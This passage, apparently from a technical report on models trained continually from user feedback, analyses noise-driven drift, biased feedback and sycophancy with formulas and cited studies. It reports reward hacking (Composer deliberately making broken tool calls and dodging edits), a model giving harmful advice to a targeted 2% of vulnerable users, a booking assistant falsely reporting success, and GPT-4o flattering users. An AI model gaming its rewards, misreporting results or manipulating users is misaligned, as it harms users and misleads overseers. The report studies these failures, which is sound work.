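This surface has equally deep valleys at x = 1 (running the tests) and x = −1 (skipping them), and a hill at x = 0 that is 0.25 higher. The physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out the missing factor in 1940. In terms of updates, his formula is

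average wait ≈ (1/η) × 2π / √( f″(1) × |f″(0)| ) × exp( 2Δf / (ηr) )

The curvature f″ is 2 in the valley and −1 on the hilltop. With r = 1, the wait is (4.44/η) × exp(0.5/η).

| Step size η | Typical distance from the valley floor | Average wait in updates | At one update every five hours | Chance of leaving within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 6,600 | 4 years | 23% |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 2 million | 1,100 years | 0.09% |
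| 0.025 | 0.08 | 86 billion | 49 million years | 1 in 50 million |

Halving the step size from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces everyday fluctuation by only about a third, but it makes the wait for a large departure from good behaviour 300 times longer. A developer who judged stability by everyday fluctuation would therefore hardly notice the difference between a model that has a large departure every few years and one that almost never does.

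At η = 0.1, the most likely escape is a run of about 30 batches, or six days, that all err in the same direction, none by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Each batch would look normal on its own, although a chart of the weight would show a steady climb. A single update could cross the hill only if its batch erred by about ten standard deviations.

Berglund cites a theorem that, for small steps, the time until a model leaves a basin follows an exponential distribution, so the time it has already spent there does not help predict when it will leave. At η = 0.1, a model that has run its tests faithfully for three years still has a 23% chance of switching in the fourth.

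Kramers' formula is exact only as the step size approaches zero. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) simulated a particle in this double well and recovered a barrier of 0.23 from its escape times, close to the true value of 0.25.

Batch size enters the exponent through r, so doubling a batch of independent reactions lengthens the wait about as much as halving the step. In *Exponential Escape Efficiency of SGD from Sharp Minima in Non-Stationary Regime*, Ibayashi and Imaizumi (2021) derive a similar law for many weights, assuming that the noise is Gaussian and strongest where the surface curves most. In their formula, quadrupling a valley's curvature halves the exponent, so the model escapes narrow valleys much sooner.

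Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) confirmed the exponential law in a linear network of 170 weights. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, they trapped the network in a poor solution and measured how long it took to reach a better one. Across a tenfold range of step sizes, the logarithm of this time rose in proportion to batch size divided by step size, almost exactly as predicted (R² = 0.991).

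The barrier they inferred from the waiting times was 0.15, about fifty times the 0.003 along the lowest path on the loss surface. They attribute the gap to the other 169 directions. But in Kramers' formula for many weights, extra directions change only the factor in front of the exponential, not the exponent. The gap may instead reflect the size of the gradient noise, which their effective temperature leaves out. Either way, a developer could not have predicted the wait from the barrier height on the loss surface alone. The experiment also shows that escape can be useful, since the noise freed the network from a bad solution.

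### Where the model spends its time

Over a long enough run, the model crosses back and forth many times. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, proved how it then divides its time. For small steps, its share of time near valley i is roughly proportional to

exp( −Eᵢ / η )

This is the Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution, which in physics gives the probability that a system at a given temperature has a given energy. Here the step size corresponds to temperature, and the "energy" Eᵢ depends on the loss surface and the noise. The theorem applies to models with many weights and to loss surfaces with many valleys. It proves that the model spends exponentially little time away from the valleys and other level points.

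If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, Eᵢ is 2fᵢ/r, where fᵢ is the loss at the bottom of valley i, so the model spends the most time in the deepest valley. Suppose the valley for skipping tests is 0.1 shallower than the valley for running them, but equally wide. With r = 1, the model skips the tests about 12% of the time at η = 0.1 and about 2% at η = 0.05.

When the noise differs between valleys, the favoured valley may not be the one with the lowest loss. Suppose the valleys are equally deep, but users react more consistently to confident reports of success, so that the noise variance is 1 in the good valley and 0.5 in the bad one. The exponent in the escape time is then twice as large for the bad valley. At η = 0.1, the model stays there about 150 times as long per visit and spends more than 99% of its time skipping tests. How long the model stays in a valley depends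 on depth divided by noise variance, so the bad valley would still be favoured if it were only slightly more than half as deep as the good one. This calculation covers a single weight, but it suggests that a model can spend more time behaving worse if users react to the worse behaviour more predictably.

These shares apply to runs much longer than the waits. At η = 0.05, the model would need many thousands of years to approach them, so the valley where it starts after pre-release training matters far more than these shares in any real deployment.

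In *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, the same group (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) later proved that the average time the model takes to find the best valley grows like exp(E/η), where η is the step size and E depends on the starting point and the obstacles the model may meet. In their example, the model starts in the middle one of three valleys, with the best valley on one side and a third valley, deeper than the middle one, on the other. The third valley determines the average time even though it is not on the direct route, because some runs fall into it and take a very long time to get out. The group ran 500 simulations at each of several step sizes, and the times grew with 1/η at close to the predicted rate. A deployed model that has slipped into bad conduct could likewise return to good conduct by itself, but the deepest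 trap within reach would determine the average delay.

### When a few updates are very large

Gaussian noise almost never produces an error of ten standard deviations. Under heavy-tailed noise such errors are rare but not negligible, because the probability of an error larger than z falls only as 1/z^α. The smaller the tail index α, the more often extreme errors occur. A single large update can then move the model past the barrier between good and bad behaviour, without a gradual climb over it.

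In *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, Nguyen, Şimşekli and colleagues (2019) studied noise with α below 2, which has infinite variance. In the limit of small noise, the time taken to leave a basin depends on the basin's width, not its depth. They also derived how small the step must be for actual updates to behave like the continuous process this result applies to.

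Heavy tails shorten the wait for an escape even when the variance is finite. If Student's t noise with α = 3 and the same variance of 1 replaces the Gaussian noise in the double well, the wait is roughly 5,000 updates at a step of η = 0.1, 40,000 at η = 0.05 and 300,000 at η = 0.025, counting only escapes by a single jump. Each halving of the step makes the wait only eight times longer. At η = 0.05, a developer who assumed Gaussian noise would expect the model to keep its habit for a thousand years, but the average is about twenty years.

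Many training programs limit the damage by gradient clipping, which caps the size of any single update. Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021) proved in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* that the model then needs several large jumps in quick succession to leave a wide basin. If the cap makes two jumps necessary in the α = 3 example, each halving of the step size makes the wait 32 times longer instead of eight. In their simulations, runs with light-tailed noise never left the basin they started in. With heavy tails and clipping, the model soon left the two narrow basins and spent nearly all its time in the two wide ones, so clipping protects good behaviour only if that behaviour lies in a wide basin.

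The measured noise in language models varies between parts of the network. In a model with 287 million weights, *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) estimated a tail index near 2, the Gaussian value, for the attention weights, but only 1.18 to 1.27, which indicates heavier tails, for one set of feed-forward weights. However, the estimate pools many weights, and a mixture of weights with different noise levels can look heavy-tailed even if the noise in each is Gaussian. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) also found heavy tails in a small language model, with noise that grew in proportion to the gradient. If that holds near the bottom of a valley, where the gradient is small, the noise there is weak and escape is harder than the examples suggest.

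Both studies concern training on ordinary text. User feedback could have heavier tails, since an outage or an organised campaign can distort a whole batch. It could also have lighter tails, because a vote or a kept edit has a limited range and averaging over a large batch makes extreme values less likely.

### What shrinking steps lock in

A developer could prevent escapes by shrinking the steps over time. With the schedule 1/(t + 9), which starts at 0.1, the noise ever added has a total variance of about 0.1, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.3. The hilltop is 1 away and feedback keeps pulling the model back, so the chance that the model ever leaves its valley is well below 1%.

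That figure is the same for both valleys. A model that is skipping its tests when the schedule begins will almost certainly keep skipping them, however many updates follow. With a constant step of 0.1, it would switch to the better habit after 6,600 updates on average. Azizian and colleagues note that the classical results for shrinking steps guarantee at best that the model reaches a local minimum, meaning the bottom of some valley.

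Shrinking the steps more slowly can avoid this. If they shrink no faster than 0.5/ln t, the probabilities of escape at successive updates add up to infinity, and the model keeps leaving each valley. In practice, a 0.5/ln t schedule hardly differs from a constant step, because the step is still 0.036 after a million updates.

An anchor can have an effect similar to that of a shrinking step. *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026) applies Kramers' formula to elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In this model, each new task raises the barriers, and the time needed to learn something qualitatively new grows without limit.

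### Why the waiting times are only illustrative

Nobody knows the barrier heights in a deployed model, and small errors in them change the predicted wait greatly. If the barrier in the double well were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the wait at η = 0.05 would be about seven times shorter. The theorems of Azizian and colleagues are similarly imprecise because they determine the exponent only up to a small error, and dividing by η magnifies that error.

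The noise is just as uncertain. The table assumes independent batches, but escapes result from runs of similar errors, and correlation makes such runs much more likely. If the errors in successive batches had a correlation of 0.5, the noise would act over long periods as if its variance were three times as large, and the wait at η = 0.05 would drop from 2 million updates to roughly 2,500. A strict upper limit on the noise could in principle make escape impossible. In the double well, every batch would have to err by less than 0.385, the strongest pull back toward the bottom of the well. Votes have a limited range, but in a large batch the resulting limit on the error is many standard deviations from the mean, so it does not prevent escape here.

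A moving target can also lower the barrier by tilting the surface until one valley becomes shallow. At η = 0.05, lowering the barrier from 0.25 to 0.10 shortens the wait by a factor of about 400. The exponential wait also gives no protection in directions where feedback exerts no pull on the weights, because there is no barrier in those directions.

### Sudden collapse in reinforcement learning

Language models trained with reinforcement learning often improve for a while and then fail abruptly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes collapse into a narrow, often degenerate behaviour as the most common failure.

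*Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports the case that looks most like noise-driven escape. A model with eight billion weights was trained on mathematics at a constant step size, with batches of 64. Its reward peaked near update 200, fell almost to zero by update 280 and did not recover. Reducing the step size over the course of training avoided the collapse. Noise-driven escape would produce this pattern, but so would any instability that large steps make worse, and the evidence is a single run. *What Broke & Why* lists the same kind of late collapse under a constant step size and names falling entropy, a loss of variety in the model's outputs, as a joint cause. Because this loss was gradual and began before the sudden drop, it suggests that training was already changing the model systematically.

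Other studies identify causes of collapse that do not require an unlucky run of batches. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found that late collapse followed a loss of alternative reasoning strategies. On one mathematics test, every standard method they tried eventually collapsed, whereas a method that kept several strategies in use stayed stable. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), small models began to confuse the special markers that separate tool calls from ordinary text. Their rewards dropped suddenly, although their underlying abilities were largely intact. Training first on examples of correct tool use made one model stable, but another still collapsed occasionally.

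Chance can still determine whether and when a systematic fault takes effect. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) trained models to reason more briefly. Every setting that penalised long wrong answers led to collapse, but a larger penalty did not always cause it sooner, and one run without the penalty also collapsed. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) rewarded small networks for agreeing with their own majority answer, and 17 of 42 runs of one network collapsed into giving the same answer to every input. The network was reinforcing its own mistakes, but the starting point and the noise determined which runs collapsed.

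*Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) imitated a single very large update by briefly raising the step size while three algorithms were learning to control a simulated running robot. One algorithm, PPO, collapsed and never recovered, while the other two continued normally. A single disturbance can therefore do permanent damage, although the researchers imposed this one and were not training a language model.

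To identify noise as the cause of collapse in a language model, researchers would have to repeat a run many times, varying the random seed, step size and batch size. If noise is the cause, collapse times should vary widely, and their average should rise as the step size η shrinks, exponentially in 1/η if the noise is Gaussian or as a power of 1/η if it is heavy-tailed. According to Farid, nobody has measured which law holds even in ordinary pretraining. Farid confirmed the exponential law for a different process in language models, in which the weights stay fixed and the noise comes from sampling. When GPT-2 was stuck repeating a phrase, its chance of breaking out depended exponentially on the gap between the scores of the repeated token and the next-highest-scoring token, divided by the sampling temperature.

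## Systematic errors in user feedback

Systematic errors in users' reactions, such as preferring responses that agree with them, make a model converge on the wrong behaviour, and more feedback only makes it converge on that behaviour more precisely.

### An error that averaging cannot remove

Suppose that each reading in the scalar model is off by a fixed amount b, in addition to the noise:

yₜ = θ*ₜ + b + εₜ

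The error then follows

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − η) eₜ + η (b + εₜ) − δ − wₜ

where δ and wₜ are the target's steady and random movements. If there is no steady movement (δ = 0), the long-run average error m satisfies m = (1 − η)m + ηb, so m = b. The step size cancels out. Around that point the weight fluctuates as before, which gives

average squared error = b² + ηr/(2 − η) + q/[η(2 − η)]

The three terms are the systematic error, the noise and the lag. When the target moves steadily, the lag δ/η is subtracted from the systematic error b before squaring, so b² becomes (b − δ/η)². Feedback that errs in the direction the target is moving can therefore offset some of the lag, while feedback that errs in the opposite direction adds to it.

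The table applies this theorem to the reply-length example, with a fixed target of 150 words and r = 400. In the last column, every reading is 20 words too high.

| Setting | Typical distance, b = 0 | Typical distance, b = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Step of 0.1 | 4.6 words | 20.5 words |
| Step of 0.025 | 2.3 words | 20.1 words |
| Step of 0.1, batches 100 times larger | 0.5 words | 20.0 words |

A hundred times as many users would improve the unbiased chatbot tenfold and the biased one by half a word.

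Systematic error also changes how often a model's conduct crosses the threshold for misbehaviour. In the earlier example of a wandering target, with the threshold 0.3 above the target, 0.14% of checkpoints misbehaved at the best step size when there was no systematic error. The share rises to 2.3% with a systematic error of b = 0.1, and to 50% with b = 0.3.

A developer cannot determine the bias b from feedback alone, because a target of 150 words with readings 20 words too high produces the same data as a target of 170 words with accurate readings. Determining b requires another source of information, such as expert reviewers or tests with known answers. If an accurate signal supplies a share 1 − w of each correction and biased feedback supplies the rest, the model settles at θ* + wb, where θ* is the true target, so halving w halves the error.

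A consistent error in users' scores is harmful only if it favours one kind of reply over another. Training depends on which replies score better than others, and that ranking stays the same if all users rate every reply one star too high. Consistent with this, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested models that learn to predict human ratings and found that systematic shifts in the ratings hardly affected accuracy, whereas random labels lowered it, and entirely random labels reduced it to about chance.

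### Approval of agreeable answers

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false, is the best-studied result of such an error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training that pursues a reward while an anchor holds the model near its original behaviour. The ideal result of such training is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

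where β grows as the anchor weakens. They prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the original model's replies, the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(β × reward).

Suppose 20% of a model's replies to a mistaken user endorse the mistake, and each of these scores 0.5 higher than a correction. Training raises the share to 40% at β = 2 and to 83% at β = 6. In the scalar model the error stops growing at b, but here only the anchor limits it. The share rises much less in models that rarely endorse the mistake to begin with. At β = 2, an original share of 0.1% rises to only 0.27%.

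Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to the people whose judgements are used to train the reward. If those people favour replies that affirm a stated view, the learned reward will be higher for those replies. In the paper's experiments, such differences were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested.

Real users show a related preference. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automatic classifiers to look for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, such as by confirming a persecution theory or scripting the user's messages to a partner. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up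 more often than average.

The classifiers make mistakes, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Still, timing is a plausible explanation for the pattern. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted and later told it they regretted sending them. A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared could not reflect that regret. Most users who acted on a distorted belief expressed no regret, so even delayed feedback would not have reflected the harm.

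### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o to all ChatGPT users after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that this update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

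This corresponds to a larger w in the scalar model. The updated GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from that of the other changes.

The update passed OpenAI's offline tests and its A/B test for different reasons. The offline tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test liked the new model, but OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this test probably shared the error of the new training signal. If users' readings centre on θ* + b, a model that has settled at θ* + b will look ideal to them.

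Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and launched the model anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Late that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good.

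### Who reacts, and when

Even if every reaction were accurate, the people who react might not represent all users. Users of a developer chat tool studied in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) rated about 0.6% of its replies. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes such ratings as "missing not at random", because whether someone rates a reply depends on how good it was.

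If a share Q of replies is satisfactory and dissatisfied users react k times as often as satisfied ones, the share of positive reactions is

Q / [Q + k(1 − Q)]

Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system whose quality was estimated at 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. Different response rates alone would explain this gap if dissatisfied users gave feedback about 9.5 times as often as satisfied users.

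Groups of users with different preferences may react at different rates, which can mislead training in a way that a uniformly low score for every reply would not. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want replies of 120 words and half want 180, and those who want short replies react three times as often. The average preference in the feedback is then 135 words instead of 150, so the systematic error b is −15 words, even though every user has reported their preference correctly.

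Correcting for selective reactions requires outside information. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated such reactions on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as a proxy for true quality. The plain average of the feedback was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they supplied rough figures for how often thumbs-up reactions arrive and how far thumbs-down reactions outnumber them. Without these figures, the corrected estimates were off by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and reaction rates fit the same counts.

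The timing of user reactions can also skew a model's training, as happened when Meta trained Llama to get heart emojis. Han and colleagues compared three versions that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, with the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
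| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Each version answered a million prompts in the live test. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%.

Because hearts often mark the end of a conversation, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training on hearts therefore made the model more likely to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn.

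The extra goodbyes explain little of the gain in hearts. If they kept their twofold advantage, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the number of hearts. Most of the 28% gain must have come from other, less visible changes, probably the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score from the model that predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals because users seldom reward a refusal. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data barely helped. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward instead, and considered the version with a weight of 0.1 a good balance.

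Under the formula θ* + wb, side effects should grow with the weight w on the biased signal. Tripling the weight roughly tripled the gain in hearts and more than tripled the loss of helpfulness. But the increase in goodbyes grew by only 60%, and safety violations did not rise further, so a single b cannot describe every behaviour.

### Failures that carry no penalty

A training pipeline can introduce its own systematic errors when it converts user reactions into rewards. Cursor found two while training Composer, both cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the developer intended.

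Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a faulty request to read a file. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to produce broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never earned a negative reward.

Discarding examples of broken calls can make those calls more common, because the probabilities of all possible outputs must sum to 1. Suppose that on a very hard task Composer makes a broken call 5% of the time and a genuine attempt 95% of the time, and that every genuine attempt fails. Training makes genuine attempts less probable, so the share of broken calls rises even though they are never rewarded. On easy tasks, successful attempts are rewarded, so broken calls become rarer. The habit therefore develops on the tasks the model is worst at. Cursor removed the incentive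 by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The other exploit involved edits, which determine part of Composer's reward. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. If a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, for example, an edit with less than an even chance of success scores worse on average than a question. Questions can be useful when a request is ambiguous, but Cursor's reward function never penalised Composer for asking too many. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

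Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because every stage from data collection to scoring can contain a flaw. But they argue that real use also makes the hacks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark exposes the cheating. Programmers who need working code notice when they don't get it, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

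This is a good argument about failures that users can see. Both of Composer's exploits left people without the edits they wanted, and they came from the way Cursor scored interactions, not from users' judgement. Even the GPT-4o case supports it somewhat, since wider use helped reveal within days what the offline tests had missed.

The argument is weaker when users approve of the failure. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, which in the scalar model assumes that b is zero. But a programmer may keep an edit for months without noticing its security flaw, and a flattered user has no reason to complain, so the model gets positive feedback for the exploit and nobody reports it.

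### Users who are easier to exploit

A systematic error that affects only a few users can cause more error overall if the model can identify those users. Suppose the reactions of 2% of users are off by b and everyone else's are accurate. A model that cannot distinguish the two groups settles 0.02b from the target, with a squared error of 0.0004b². If it can distinguish them, it is accurate for 98% of users and off by b for the rest, so the average squared error is 0.02b², fifty times larger.

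In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this effect with simulated users. They repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-style feedback generated by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. Most users rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to give in. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. It could identify the 2% from background details in the conversation, even when those details did not describe them as gullible.

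This model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding conventional safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice. In a separate setting, a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking.

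The simulated users responded to harmful advice far more predictably than real people would, and Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce such targeting, but not that such targeting is common. In the Claude data, the potential for distorted beliefs or actions was greater when users showed signs of vulnerability. This is not evidence that Claude had learned to single out vulnerable users, because they may make different requests.

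Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied what happens when Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI, learns from users' reactions. In simulated conversations, they chose among candidate replies by how likely each was to make the user agree. This raised the predicted chance that users would return by 1.47 percentage points, nearly as much as the 1.54 points from using a combination of 26 signals that included insight, complaints and distress.

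When the reward was based on agreement alone, simulated users wrote 2.4 fewer words per message and expressed distress less often. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as people disclosing less rather than feeling better. A developer who tracked only distress and return rates would have counted both changes as improvements. With the combined reward, message length and distress hardly changed.

Slingshot AI then trained a model on the combined reward and tested it for three weeks on about 6,700 users per group. The share of users who returned after a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, and users expressed more insight and positive feeling. Zhu and colleagues did not test the agreement-only reward on real users because of the risk to vulnerable people, so its harms have only been predicted from simulation. The live test did not measure clinical symptoms.

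### Random and systematic errors compared

Researchers can separate the effects of noise and systematic error when they know the right answers and introduce the mistakes themselves. Most such experiments train models on mathematics or code, with an automatic checker in place of the user.

Random mistakes weaken the signal without changing its direction. If a checker reverses each verdict with probability p, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p. More generally, the factor is

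J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures a checker's reliability by J, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The paper predicts that a model learns more slowly than with a perfect checker when J is between zero and one, learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. A checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones has a J of 0.5, so it still provides half the signal of a perfect checker.

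*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of the 0.890 achieved with correct rewards. At 30%, it was two points below that score, though the margins of error allow somewhat larger losses in both cases. Reversing the results for individual answers did more harm. When a small language model judged the code instead, the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.900 for correct rewards. This result does not isolate the effect of systematic error, because it comes from a single run and the judge's mistakes differed from the random reversals in both number and kind.

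In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker with one deliberate fault at a time. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random verdicts reversed | slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | slower learning, similar final level |
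| Rejects right answers written in English | much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | collapses to near zero |

Wrongful rejections did limited damage because the models could learn to avoid them. For example, one model started answering in Chinese, which got its answers past a checker that rejected English. Wrongful approvals were worse, since a model that has found an easy way to earn full reward gets no additional reward for improving.

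The two trigger words had different effects because they accompanied different behaviours. "Certainly" usually opened a sound calculation. "Python" appeared with fake code followed by an invented result, so rewarding the word also rewarded bad arithmetic. Like "Certainly", the goodbyes at Meta earn approval and can appear in an otherwise good reply.

One variation closely matches the b of the scalar model. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. The narrower checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training but led to worse results, probably because it consistently pushed the model's answers in one direction.

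Occasional correct checks helped more than the scalar model would suggest. The formula θ* + wb predicts that 90% of the error remains if one update in ten uses accurate feedback, but in the experiments, this rate of correct checks rescued most of the runs that had stalled. Once a model triggers the faulty checker every time, all its answers earn the same reward from it, so only the correct checks distinguish good answers from bad. Runs that had collapsed needed a correct check every two updates because the habit rewarded in those runs conflicted with correct arithmetic.

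Other results look contradictory because they involve different kinds of error. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy declined steadily as the share of wrong answer labels rose, with no safe level. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, points out that those wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, so they reinforced errors the model was already inclined to make. Random reversals, such as those in the programming experiment, do not reinforce such errors. Systematic errors that a model cannot exploit often do little harm. In one of the reviewed studies, flawed tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on other problems hardly changed.

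The evidence comes mostly from one family of models. Gupta and Joshi count 44 studies that trained a Qwen model, out of 46 that trained any model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Experiments on such a model could make faulty feedback look less harmful than it is.

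## When the model's own conduct shapes its feedback

So far, the target has either been fixed or changed independently of the model's behaviour. But people adjust to the tools they use. Someone who gets long replies every day may come to expect them, and a programmer whose assistant handles small edits well may start sending it bigger ones. A model can also shape its feedback directly, when it trains on its own attempts. In both cases, an error can influence later feedback in a way that reinforces the error.

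### A target that follows the model

Suppose that users respond to the model, so that the target depends on the weight:

θ* = a + κθ

Here a is the fixed part of the target and κ is the strength of the response. In the reply-length example, take a = 30 and κ = 0.8. Users of a chatbot that writes 100 words come to want 110, and users of one that writes 200 come to want 190. Only at 150 words do people want exactly what they get. This equilibrium is at

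θ̄ = a / (1 − κ)

The distance from it, eₜ = θₜ − θ̄, follows

eₜ₊₁ = [1 − η(1 − κ)] eₜ + η εₜ

When the model strays, the target goes part of the way with it, so feedback pulls back with only 1 − κ of its former strength. The noise is as large as before. The same calculation that gave the basic noise floor now gives

V = ηr / [(1 − κ)(2 − η(1 − κ))]

The table uses a step of 0.1. The third column applies the formula to the reply-length example, where r = 400.

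| κ | Noise floor, r = 1 | Typical distance from equilibrium | Updates to remove 99% of a starting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 4.6 words | 44 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 6.4 words | 90 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 10 words | 228 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 20 words | 919 |

At κ = 1 the pull disappears and the weight wanders like a random walk. In the reply-length example, it would typically be 84 words from its starting point after a year of 1,750 updates. When κ is above 1, the feedback pushes the model away from the equilibrium. At κ = 1.1, its distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 70 updates, or every two weeks at that rate.

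A developer who checks only whether replies suit current users would miss most of this drift. The gap between the model and the current target is 1 − κ times the model's distance from equilibrium. At κ = 0.8 the gap is typically 2 words, compared with 4.6 words if users did not respond to the model's behaviour at all. Users therefore appear more satisfied, even though reply length strays twice as far from equilibrium.

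Systematic error grows in the same way and is just as hard to detect. If every reading is 20 words too high, the model settles at (30 + 20)/0.2 = 250 words, 100 words above the old equilibrium. By then users want 230 words, so comparing the model's output with their current wishes would show an error of only 20 words.

Smaller steps can restore the old noise floor, but they make correction much slower. At κ = 0.8, the developer has to cut the step from 0.1 to 0.021, and the model then takes about 1,090 updates, or seven and a half months, to lose 99% of a starting error. Tracking is also worse. If *a* moves steadily, the equilibrium moves five times as fast and the pull towards it is five times weaker, so the model lags 25 times as far behind. Cutler and colleagues proved that their tracking guarantees extend to moving equilibria of this kind "with essentially no loss in efficiency", but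 their result applies when the influence is weak.

These results are theorems about the scalar model. The value of κ for deployed language models is unknown and probably differs between behaviours. A developer could estimate it by giving two groups of users different reply lengths for several weeks, then comparing the lengths each group prefers.

### When repeated retraining converges

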